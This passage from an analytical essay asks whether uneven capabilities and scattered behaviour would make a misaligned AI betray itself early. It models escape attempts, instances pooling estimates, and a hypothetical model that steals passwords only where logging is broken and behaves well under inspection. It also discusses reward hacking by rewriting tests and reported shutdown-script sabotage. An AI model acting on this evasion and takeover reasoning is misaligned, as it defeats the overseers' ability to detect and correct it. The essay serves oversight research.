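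Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, traces this unevenness to training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he wrote that evolution shaped human brains to keep a tribe alive in the jungle, while developers shape language models to imitate text, collect rewards on maths puzzles and win users' votes. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, so a model's abilities "spike" around tasks like mathematics and programming. The pattern persisted in 2026. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy marvelling that Claude Opus 4.7 could rework a 100,000-line program and yet tell him to walk to a car wash. Karpathy said "you fly" on tasks that resemble the reinforcement learning, but "you're going to struggle" on tasks outside the training data.

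Toner, of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives several reasons why this might continue. Some work is hard to score, such as business strategy, where years may pass before anyone knows whether a decision was good. Some depends on knowledge that nobody can paste into a prompt. For example, one of her colleagues manages research grants and has to know which of the university's guidance documents are out of date and whom to call when a form doesn't work. Other work involves opponents who try to make the AI fail, or skills people learn with their hands.

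An AI planning to escape its developers would face most of these difficulties at once. It can practise programming on thousands of problems that software marks right or wrong, but it gets no comparable practice at escaping, so it learns little from training about its odds of success. Much of what it would need to know about the developer's security is in the heads of the security staff, who may be setting traps. The AI could therefore be very good at breaking into a computer but still misjudge whether anyone will notice.

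Suppose an AI's plan has three parts, all of which must succeed: breaking in, copying itself to another machine, and going unnoticed for a week. The AI estimates its chances at 95%, 90% and 90%, which gives it about a 77% chance overall. If the true chance of going unnoticed is 30%, the plan has only about a 26% chance of success. An AI willing to act at 75% would go ahead and probably fail.

That requires a weakness the AI doesn't know about. Toner gives an example from AI Village, a website where AI models pursue goals together or in competition. Google's Gemini ran a merchandise shop there and then wrote a blog post about it, in which it blamed technical bugs for its problems, including a publish button that didn't respond. According to an editor's note, Gemini had failed to click in the right places, though Toner adds that one bug was real. Misplaced clicks are very different from a misjudged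 escape, and an AI that is bad at estimating its chances could also underestimate them and wait longer than it needed to.

Unevenness might also make an escape attempt less likely to work. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system with very uneven skills may depend on people to cover its gaps, and so arguably poses less risk of escaping their control. It also suggests that a model whose weakest skills are improving and evening out may be developing the ability to carry out complex plans.

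### How long the gaps last

Whether jaggedness gives any lasting protection depends on how quickly developers fix the weak spots. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to track this. For each task they compare the model with people:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks, so a model that beats people by the same margin on every task scores zero. On a mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 13 questions right against a human average of 6.24, a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, it got 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, about 1.50. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, did slightly better on the mathematics contest and rose to 75% on the puzzles, and its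 index fell to 0.91.

Morris and colleagues offer this as a worked example of their method, and two tasks can't show whether models in general are becoming less jagged. They also cap each z-score, at 3 in their example, to stop extreme scores from dominating the index. A model that was four standard deviations above people at one task and ten above them at another would therefore get an index of zero, although its abilities would still be very uneven. A falling index may mean only that the model's weaknesses are no longer weaknesses by human standards.

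In *The Shape of AI* (2025), on his blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick explains why a gap in AI ability can close suddenly. Mollick, who introduced the idea of a "jagged frontier" with co-authors in 2023, borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. When a weakness stands in the way of something valuable, AI companies concentrate on it, as they did with mathematics, once a well-known weakness. AI systems also used to build presentation slides by writing code because they were poor at generating images. Once Google had a model that could draw legible text, its software could make each slide as a picture.

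This is a good reason not to rely on any particular blind spot, but Mollick doesn't conclude that jaggedness will disappear. Every jump in capability so far has left new areas where people are still needed, and in late 2025 he suggested that models' inability to remember new tasks permanently might persist. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, though they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to overcome every relative weakness.

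The order in which an AI gains skills matters more for premature defection than how uneven its skills are overall. Toner urges people to pay attention to this order instead of skipping ahead to the point where AI can do everything. An AI may act too soon if it learns to break into computers well before it learns to predict how people will react. If it learns to predict reactions first, it may stay quiet until it can win, as a commenter on Hubinger's argument suggested. Commercial pressure probably favours some kinds of judgement over others. Customers want an agent that knows when its own code is likely to fail, and a developer can check such predictions automatically. It is much harder to check predictions about whether a security team will see through a deception, so that skill may well lag behind.

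### Constant aims, changing conduct

A more capable model can also vary more because it detects more differences between situations. A clerk who can't tell a forged passport from a real one has to treat both travellers alike, and will behave less uniformly after learning to spot forgeries. If a model has one fixed response to each situation it can distinguish, detecting one yes-or-no fact allows at most two responses, and detecting three allows up to eight.

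Behavior can vary in these ways without any change of aim. A general who wants to win a war will advance in one valley and retreat in another, and a good poker player bluffs at irregular intervals because opponents could exploit a habit. Someone who saw only the moves might call both of them inconsistent. But their preferences stay the same everywhere, unlike those of Grace's agent with the Tuesday prices, and only their opportunities differ.

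Suppose a misaligned model works in a hundred offices and wants to steal passwords from all of them. It counts a successful theft as worth 1 and getting caught as a loss of 9. If its chance of success is p, its expected gain is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

so it should try only where p is above 90%. In ninety-nine of the offices the chance is 45%. In the last one the logging system has broken, and the chance is 99%. A weaker model that can't tell the offices apart goes by the average, about 46%, and never steals anything. A stronger model recognises the office with the broken logs, steals the passwords there and behaves perfectly in the other ninety-nine.

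The stronger model's conduct varies more, but the variation makes its goals harder to detect. An auditor who inspects ten offices at random will miss the thefts nine times out of ten. If the auditor starts by restoring the logs, the model will behave well during every inspection. The heterogeneity safeguard helps little here, because this model misbehaves only where it is likely to succeed.

Models that are better at telling cases apart can also vary less. The shop assistant paid late refunds when the customer pleaded, although the pleading was irrelevant. A more capable model would treat a pleading email and a curt one alike if they described the same case. As models improve, differences caused by irrelevant wording might therefore shrink while differences caused by real opportunities to misbehave grow. An overall measure of consistency could then rise even though a misaligned model had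 become harder to catch.

A discerning schemer won't necessarily vary its behavior either. If the model in the hundred offices believes that one in ten broken logging systems is a trap, its chance of success there falls from 99% to about 89%, just below its threshold for attempting the theft. It will then behave well everywhere. Decoys can therefore prevent the theft, but only while the model can't tell them from logging systems that are really broken, and the auditor still learns nothing about the model's aims.

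Hägele and colleagues' method of studying errors has the same problem. According to the LessWrong critique, they basically assume deceptive schemers away. A team member disagreed, replying that a schemer's failures would be consistent because it would reliably bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That may be true of everything the schemer eventually does, but a schemer that is waiting for a better opportunity gives the right answers during testing, so there are no errors to classify.

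## Which kinds of variation would expose a misaligned model

Hubinger expects a misaligned AI to stay silent, while titotal expects it to blunder early. Simple arithmetic can produce either result. Two calculations with hypothetical numbers illustrate which assumptions matter most, but they don't predict anything about real systems.

### A thousand instances

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 instances of a misaligned model, and each has on average a 1% chance of defecting prematurely at some point in its work. If the instances slip independently of each other, the chance that none of them ever does is

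0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%, so a slip is almost certain. If all the instances act alike, the thousand count as one, and the chance of silence is 99%. The average instance is equally likely to slip in both cases.

Real instances would probably fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe such cases with the beta-binomial distribution, in which all trials in a batch share a success rate, but the rate varies between batches. Here a batch is all the instances that run on one set of weights. Training might produce a model whose instances slip one time in ten or one time in ten thousand, and nobody knows beforehand which. Once training has fixed the rate, each instance slips independently at that rate.

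An urn gives the same result without the formula. Put one red ball and 99 black balls in it, and draw one ball for each instance, with red meaning premature defection. After each draw, put the ball back along with another of the same colour. Every well-behaved instance then makes the next one more likely to behave well, because it is a sign that training produced a low rate. The chance of drawing a thousand black balls in a row is

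99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × … × 1098/1099 = 99/1099 ≈ 9%

since everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator.

The correlation among instances is 1 divided by one more than the starting number of balls, which here is 1/101, or about 0.01. After one red draw, two of the urn's 101 balls are red, so one slip raises the chance of another from 1% to about 2%. The formula also works with fractions of a ball. Starting with 0.09 red and 8.91 black balls keeps the average chance of a slip at 1% but raises the correlation to 0.1.

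| Correlation among instances | Chance that a second instance slips if one has | Chance that none of 1,000 slips | Chance that none of 1,000,000 slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 2% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 65% | 35% |
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

A slight shared disposition therefore removes most of the protection. Running more copies makes up for a correlation of 0.01, but at 0.1 there is still a 35% chance that none of a million copies slips. In more than half of the cases in the 0.1 row, training has produced a slip rate below one in ten thousand. The expected number of slips among 1,000 instances is still ten, because when any occur, there are about 29 on average.

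If slips are correlated across instances, a year without any should also reassure a developer less. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is misaligned, and knows that an aligned model would never cause a false alarm. After 1,000 instances finish their work without a slip, the developer's estimate should fall to about 0.001% if slips are independent, but only to 14% if their correlation is 0.1.

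The correlation between instances doesn't by itself determine the chance that none of them slips, because very different spreads of slip rates can produce the same correlation. Suppose 90% of the models that training could produce never slip, while instances of the rest slip 10% of the time. The average rate is 1% and the correlation is about 0.09, but the chance that none of 1,000 instances of the same model slips is 90%. Now suppose every possible model sometimes slips, at a rate of 0.5% for 97.5% of them and 20.5% for the others. The average is again 1% and the correlation is about 0.1, but the chance that none of the 1,000 instances slips is only 0.6%.

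So it matters a great deal whether training can bring the rate of slips across all of a model's instances close to zero. Hubinger's deceptive AI would have a rate that low because it understands that it should wait. titotal argues that some minds at every known level of intelligence sometimes act foolishly. If that also holds among instances of a single model, the rate can't fall below some minimum, and with enough copies one of them will slip.

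These correlations are between instances' slips, and instances with identical goals may still slip independently. If something in the weights causes one instance to misjudge its chances, the others will probably make the same mistake. They probably won't if the cause is a misleading document in that instance's own task.

### The hastiest instance

The calculation so far treats a slip as random and ignores when it happens. Suppose instead that the instances gain access to more systems each week, raising their true chance of seizing control by one percentage point. Each instance acts once it estimates that chance at 80%. The estimates are normally distributed around the true chance with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and each instance's error stays the same from week to week.

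The average instance acts on time, but the most optimistic one acts much earlier. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the largest of n such errors lies above the average, in standard deviations:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

The formula gives about 3.2 for a thousand instances and 4.9 for a million. The first attempt therefore comes about 32 weeks ahead of the average instance with a thousand instances, when the true chance of success is 48%, and about 49 weeks ahead with a million, when the chance is 31%. A thousandfold increase in copies lengthens the warning by only about half. For titotal's simulation of a thousand plotters, the formula puts the average first attack at about 3.5 years, close to the simulated result.

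Better judgement has a much larger effect on the warning time, which it shortens, than extra copies, which lengthen it. If the noise falls from ten points to five, the first of a thousand instances acts only 16 weeks early. Cutting the number of instances from a thousand to twelve would have about the same effect. With the lower noise, the true chance of success when that instance acts is 64%, so the attempt is premature by the instance's own standard but will probably succeed, and a successful attempt gives no warning.

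Shared errors matter less here than in the urn calculation. If half the variance in the estimates is common to all the instances, the first one still acts about 23 weeks ahead of the average, and if nine-tenths is common, about 10 weeks. This is because the opportunity keeps improving until an instance acts, while slips in the urn calculation occur at a fixed rate. But the shared error can delay the whole group as easily as hurry it.

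Intelligent instances might also correct for this problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning agents can each launch an initiative on their own judgement, somebody launches it more often than is best for the group. Plotting AIs would face the same difficulty, and an instance that knows it is one of a thousand should suspect that the first to feel ready is just the most overconfident. If their estimates of the chance of success had noise of five points, each could compensate by waiting for an estimate of 96%. The first attempt would then come, on average, when the true chance was 80%, so the noise would no longer provide a warning even though it was as large as before.

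The instances could do even better by comparing estimates. The average of a thousand independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of ten points, has a standard deviation of only about 0.3. Sailors planning a mutiny similarly sound each other out and wait until enough of the crew will join, but anyone they approach may report them. titotal thinks a cartel of AIs could well be detectable and that its members would have strong incentives to betray it. This argument is more convincing for AIs from different developers than for copies of one model, which may have no reason to betray each other.

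### What the arithmetic leaves out

Someone has to notice the misbehaviour and recognise what it is. If people recognise only a fraction q of premature defections, and n independent instances each defect with probability p, the chance that nobody learns anything is

(1 − pq)^n

If a thousand instances each have an independent 1% chance of defecting, the chance that people recognise none of the defections is 37% when they recognise one case in ten, and 90% when they recognise one in a hundred. The lower recognition rate removes most of the protection that independence provided, even though the instances' behaviour has not changed.

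People might struggle to recognize an early attack as a warning, because the instance that is worst at judging its chances may also be bad at carrying out an attack. titotal accepts that a laughable first attempt could lull people into feeling safe, but expects them to understand the danger once stronger attempts follow. The post also suggests that one exposed attack might provoke others, because the remaining AIs would expect a crackdown. But that sequence requires several instances to act early, and correlation between instances makes it less likely that even one will. The cause of a larger disaster can also be unclear. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* discusses whether people would know if AI had caused a pandemic. It also warns that a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while hardly slowing its development.

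Both calculations also assume that an instance is equally likely to defect wherever it works. Suppose monitors catch every defection by 500 of the instances but only one in a hundred defections by the other 500. If every instance has a 1% chance of defecting, the chance that no defection is detected is about 0.6%. If the model can tell when it is being monitored, its monitored instances may never defect while the rest do so 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but the chance that no defection is detected rises to 90%. Variation that depends on monitoring therefore doesn't help expose a misaligned model, even though it makes the model's behavior less consistent.

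Greater capability can also change the numbers that the calculations hold fixed. If a stronger model's average rate of premature defection falls from 1% to 0.01%, there is a 90% chance that none of a thousand instances will defect prematurely, even if they are fully independent. A developer would need a hundred thousand instances to restore the original chance of seeing at least one defection. Greater capability might also make the true chance of success rise by ten points a week instead of one, and a 32-point lead would then last only about three weeks.

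The threshold for acting could be lower or higher. An instance that expects to be replaced soon might act on an estimated 50% chance of success. With the original noise of ten points, the first of a thousand such instances would then act when the true chance was only 18%. titotal imagines a more extreme case, a flawed AI that values a takeover so highly that it acts on a one-in-a-million chance. An instance with more to lose, or more confidence in its successors, might wait for an estimate of 95%. The first of a thousand would then act when the true chance was 63%, and would probably succeed. Stronger models might well be more patient, but that also depends on what they want and how soon they expect to be replaced or exposed.

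### What the evidence has to settle

The case for expecting an early exposure would weaken if models became less erratic, if they came to vary mainly with oversight, or if their copies made the same mistakes. Four questions about real models bear on this:

- Does scatter fall as models become more capable? Scatter is a source of independent slips. If an instance makes a fresh estimate of its chances in every task, with fresh noise, then a thousand instances doing a thousand tasks each have up to a million opportunities to be wildly overconfident. Evidence about scatter in mathematics or programming is only indirectly relevant, because a model could become reliable at both and stay erratic in judging whether it can deceive people.

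- Do a model's values hold across contexts? If they do, one instance's slip tells the developer a lot about the others. If its aims change with its role or its instructions, some instances may want to defect while others don't, and those that do may have very different thresholds. That makes an early attempt more likely, but it also gives the developer an excuse to blame the instance's prompt and leave the model in use.

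- Does conduct come to depend on perceived oversight? A model that behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching may look inconsistent to a researcher who can compare the two situations. The developer's ordinary monitoring would see only the better half of its conduct.

- Do copies and successive versions become more alike? Researchers can put several instances in the same tempting situation and measure how much one instance's misbehaviour raises the chance of another's, as in the second column of the table. Versions need a separate test. An older, weaker version might give the game away for its successor, but only if the two share the same aims and the older one is still worse at judging its chances.

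## Whether repeated runs agree more in stronger models

The simplest way to measure scatter is to ask a model the same question many times and see how often its answers differ. If stronger models scatter less, a misaligned one will make fewer random slips. The best-known experiment, by Hägele and colleagues, seemed to show that larger models are often less consistent on hard questions. Later researchers reanalysed the same data and found that larger models are more consistent. These results can both be right, because the original analysis measured the share of a model's error that comes from scatter, while the reanalysis measured the amount of scatter.

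### Steady errors and scattered errors

Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale twice. One scale reads 72 both times, so its error is steady. Another reads 68 and then 72, which is right on average but scattered. A third reads 71 and then 75, so it has both faults. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average reading and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their average. The third scale's readings average 73, so its bias is 3 and its squared bias is 9. Each reading is 2 away from 73, so the variance is 4. The squared bias and the variance add up to 13, which is also the average of the two squared errors, 1 and 25.

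Hägele and colleagues define a model's error-incoherence as

error-incoherence = variance / error

The share of error that comes from variance is 0 for the first scale, 1 for the second and about 0.31 for the third. For a whole set of questions, it is the sum of the variance on every question divided by the total error. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, which is bias, while one that fits Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory should fail differently each time, which is variance.

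They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's openly available model family. All the models can write out their reasoning before answering. They were current in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), tried to fix bugs in real software from SWE-bench, and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each question or bug at least 30 times.

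On the science and general-knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues put ten different sets of example questions before each question and took three answers with each set. The variance they measured there therefore combines scatter between identical runs with variation caused by the different examples. On the software and attitude questions, they ran the same input each time.

### More thinking, more scatter

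Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more before answering. It was also higher on software bugs that took more actions to fix. On open-ended attitude questions, the differences in meaning between answers also mostly grew with the length of the reasoning. In an extreme case picked as an illustration, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt.

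Models think longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

This comparison holds the question constant, but the question itself might still explain the result. Suppose a physics problem has one obvious formula, which leads quickly to answer B, and several roundabout methods that can plausibly end at A, C or D. Students or models using the roundabout methods would give more varied answers than those using the formula. Long reasoning would then accompany inconsistency without causing it, because the question's longer methods lead to a wider range of plausible answers.

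The cause of the scatter may not matter much for the heterogeneity safeguard. Planning a move against one's overseers seems more like a problem with many indirect routes than a quiz question, so instances that think about it for a long time might reach different conclusions whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting whether further training would remove the scatter.

Raising a model's reasoning budget, a setting developers offer, had a different effect from the model reasoning longer on its own. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more room to backtrack and correct its mistakes. An unusually long attempt at a familiar kind of question may instead be a sign that the model is struggling.

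They also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose a model starts with a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.6, so its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.15 and the error-incoherence to 0.43. Averaging 32 cuts them to about 0.02 and 0.09.

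Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for many real-world actions, because an agent can't repeat an action such as deleting a database and average the results. But it can consider 32 times whether to delete the database before acting. A single misaligned instance could also average several of its own estimates of a plot's chances, just as many instances could pool theirs, though this would not correct a mistake that it made every time.

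### What happened as models grew

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy.

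Error-incoherence can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 3. The small model's error-incoherence is 0.4, and the large model's is 0.6. Something similar happened with Qwen3. As the models grew, bias shrank at about the same rate in all five groups, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hardest questions than on the easy ones.

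Two other openly available families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, gave similar results. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, and Llama 3 showed the same tendency on GPQA but not on MMLU. In all three families, the trend depended on how hard the questions were.

Hägele and colleagues also ran a much simpler test, training small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, the models finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

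This experiment is less like ordinary variation between repeated runs than it may seem. The models always chose their most probable next token, so their output was not random, and the variation came from the 4,096 different starting points. The largest model tested was also more than six thousand times smaller than the largest Qwen3 model. The result shows that learning a target and learning to reach it can happen separately, but it is weak evidence about which comes first in a model that can run a business or plan an escape.

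Hägele and colleagues make an important exception to their conclusion. Bias can come from a model failing to learn what its developers rewarded, or from developers rewarding the wrong thing. The researchers expect variance and the first kind of bias to approach zero as models become more capable, and they worry that the second kind would then make up most of the error. For example, if a company rewards a programming agent whenever the tests pass, a very capable agent might learn to rewrite the tests every time, and its error-incoherence would then be close to zero.

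### The word "coherence"

Hägele and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. It had already caused an argument on LessWrong, much of it about the name they chose for their ratio. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that most people would take "incoherent" to mean confused. The post's example is a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, so it scores as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent.

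One author accepted the point about the broken model but thought the nearly perfect one would be much safer than a model with the opposite balance. The author reasoned that if the nearly perfect model ever pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, that goal would change between instances and from one moment to the next.

That reasonably describes what a failure would look like, but the chance of a warning also depends on how often failures happen. Suppose a model fails at random in one task out of a million. Its error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible value, but a thousand instances doing one task each would have only about a 0.1% chance of at least one failure. The calculations about premature defection depend on the failure rate, which error-incoherence doesn't measure.

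In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a member of the "Hot Mess" team conceded that the word "coherence" was confusing and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact description. The team member listed two other kinds of coherence that the "Hot Mess" paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one run resemble each other. The team member also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety, especially for AI far more capable than people.

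The two sides disagreed more about model size. The critique argued that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or improved as models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. An author answered that the overall conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Two of the three settings showed a clear rise in error-incoherence, and only the language models gave mixed results.

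But the two clear results came from Sohl-Dickstein's small 2023 opinion survey and from the tiny models in the mathematical valley. Neither is much evidence of how large language models behave. The paper's more cautious summary, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered, fits the evidence better than the claim that larger models are often more incoherent.

One commenter thought the experiments were relevant to AI risk even so. People who fear a takeover often expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such an AI should fail consistently, because it would competently pursue the wrong goal. Scattered failures are therefore evidence against this fear, though the commenter called that evidence extremely weak. The critic replied that both bias and variance would probably fall as models improved, and that deception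 would remain possible whichever fell faster.

In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They still suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden goal, and imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. However, they now call their results "a piece of evidence" for this instead of "evidence". They also replaced a heading about shifting safety research priorities with the milder advice to worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers score it.

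*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the incoherence ratio combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, two models with the same score could need different fixes, and a decrease in one kind of failure might hide an increase in another.

### Eight answers out of nine

A more basic problem is that the ratio can rise simply because a model gets more questions right. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) showed this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* by scoring invented sets of answers with Hägele and colleagues' code. Each set has nine answers to a three-option question whose correct answer is A. The last three columns of the table show ordinary measures of disagreement for the same answers.

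| Answers A, B, C | Error-incoherence | Answer entropy | Self-disagreement | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the model's most common one. Self-disagreement is the chance that two of the model's answers, picked at random, differ. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the options, and is zero when they are all the same. By all three measures, a model that answers A eight times out of nine and one that answers B eight times out of nine are equally consistent. On error-incoherence, the first model gets the highest possible score and the second a very low one. The first model also scores as more incoherent than one that spreads its answers evenly over all three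 options.

The cause is the way the code averages answers. It treats an answer of A as a probability of almost 1 for A and about one in a trillion for each other option. To average nine answers, it multiplies the nine probabilities for each option, takes the ninth root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If A is correct and the model answers A eight times and B once, this gives about 0.05 for A and 0.00000000002 for B before rescaling, and A gets practically all the probability afterwards. The average answer is therefore correct, so the bias is zero and the code counts the one wrong answer entirely as variance.

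When one answer is clearly the most common, the ratio on a single question is approximately

error-incoherence ≈ share of answers that differ from the most common one / share of answers that are wrong

This is 1 for the first model (1/9 divided by 1/9) and 0.125 for the second (1/9 divided by 8/9).

Hägele and colleagues also tried a version that uses ordinary averages and squared differences, and found similar trends. That version has a related weakness. If a model gives the right answer with probability a and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, its squared bias is 2(1 − a)² and its variance is 2a(1 − a). The error is their sum, 2(1 − a). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of a, which is the model's accuracy on that question. The two models in the example would score 0.89 and 0.11.

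The same thing can happen over a whole test. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The weaker one gets five questions right seven times out of ten and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five. It makes 65 errors, of which 15 are departures from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.23. The stronger one gets nine questions right nine times out of ten and always gives the same wrong answer to the last. It makes 19 errors, of which nine are departures from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.47. The stronger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because there are fewer questions it always gets wrong.

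The ratio may still be useful to someone who wants to know what sort of errors remain, because a model that usually answers correctly and occasionally slips does have random errors. But it can't show whether stronger models give conflicting answers more often. Graham and colleagues also overstate what they are refuting. They describe the earlier paper as claiming that coherence gets worse with model size, whereas its abstract says that the effect of size depends on the experiment.

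### The same data with other measures

Graham and colleagues then rescored the real answers of the three openly available families using entropy, self-disagreement, the flip rate and what they call the lapse rate, which is how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. In all three families, the other four measures were lower in the largest model than in the smallest. The same was true on GPQA, both for the hardest fifth and for the full set.

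This is fairly good evidence that larger models in the same family answer a fixed set of questions more consistently across repeated runs. It compares only the smallest and largest models in each family, so it doesn't show that consistency improves at every step in size. The questions are also multiple-choice, and a model that knows the answer is likely to repeat it, so part of the gain in consistency may come from greater knowledge.

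The finding about longer reasoning mostly holds after the rescoring. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, so if accuracy alone were driving the ratio, the ratio should usually have been lower on those questions, but it was higher. Variance also grew with the length of reasoning, both in absolute terms and as a share of the error.

The two analyses suggest that stronger models are more consistent across repeated runs of the same task, but that a model becomes less consistent as tasks get harder. People also give stronger models harder tasks. For example, a company that upgrades its chatbot may have the new model run a six-hour investigation instead of answering emails, and could see more variation than before. A misaligned model's slips would then become rarer only if its ability grew faster than the difficulty of what it tries to do.

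### Contradictions without an excuse

Graham and colleagues point out that a model's answers can vary because of ambiguity or indifference, not only confusion. As an example of ambiguity, they cite an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked models to work through a series of problems but also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The models had apparently interpreted the original instructions differently from run to run.

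A model with no preference can look inconsistent when a question forces it to choose. For example, researchers have asked models whether they would save the lives of people from one country or another. An indifferent model still has to name a country, and may name a different one the next time. When Ariba Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to such comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time.

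To rule out these excuses as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions on matters where a sensible agent should have a settled position. Some were requests for advice with serious consequences, such as whether a person who has had four beers in two hours can drive home. Others were about the model itself, such as what it would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Models answered in their own words and could reply that a question was unclear. Giving that reply every time counted as consistent.

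Each model answered every question 20 times. A judge, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 answers side by side and sorted them into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of this sorting:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and H is measured in nats. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If 19 agree and one contradicts them, H is about 0.2. An even split between two positions gives 0.69, and 20 incompatible answers give 3.0.

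Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, had an average entropy of only 0.06 nats across 20 answers to each question. All 20 answers matched on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. If only one of the 20 answers differed whenever there was any disagreement, that average would mean about one in every 66 answers differed.

That rate is low for a chatbot but might still be high for a conspiracy, because if a thousand instances each had an independent one-in-66 chance of slipping, at least one almost certainly would. The test also can't reliably detect much rarer slips, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives a contradictory answer 1% of the time has about an 82% chance of giving none in 20 attempts. And a model's answer about what it would do with access to outside servers may not match what it would actually do.

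Thirteen of the sixteen models also answered without any extended reasoning, and the other three used only a little. Judging by Hägele and colleagues' results, Graham and colleagues tested the models under the conditions where answers should scatter least. Longer reasoning about the same questions might have produced more disagreement.

Graham and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these models are coherent. They designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions and chose the questions by their own judgement of what is clear and important. Developers train their models to have settled answers to much the same questions, which could favour the companies' standard models. The judge could also introduce bias because it is one of the sixteen models, though it was fairly reliable in their checks. When they shuffled the answers and judged them again, it agreed with itself 92% of the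 time on whether a set contained one position or several, and a much smaller model agreed with it equally often.

### Misaligned models that can't keep their story straight

Graham and colleagues gave the same test to "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately made worse so they can study them, much as biologists study laboratory mice. Researchers usually make them by finetuning an ordinary model on one narrow bad habit. For example, training a model to write code with hidden security holes can make it express hostile or power-seeking views on unrelated subjects.

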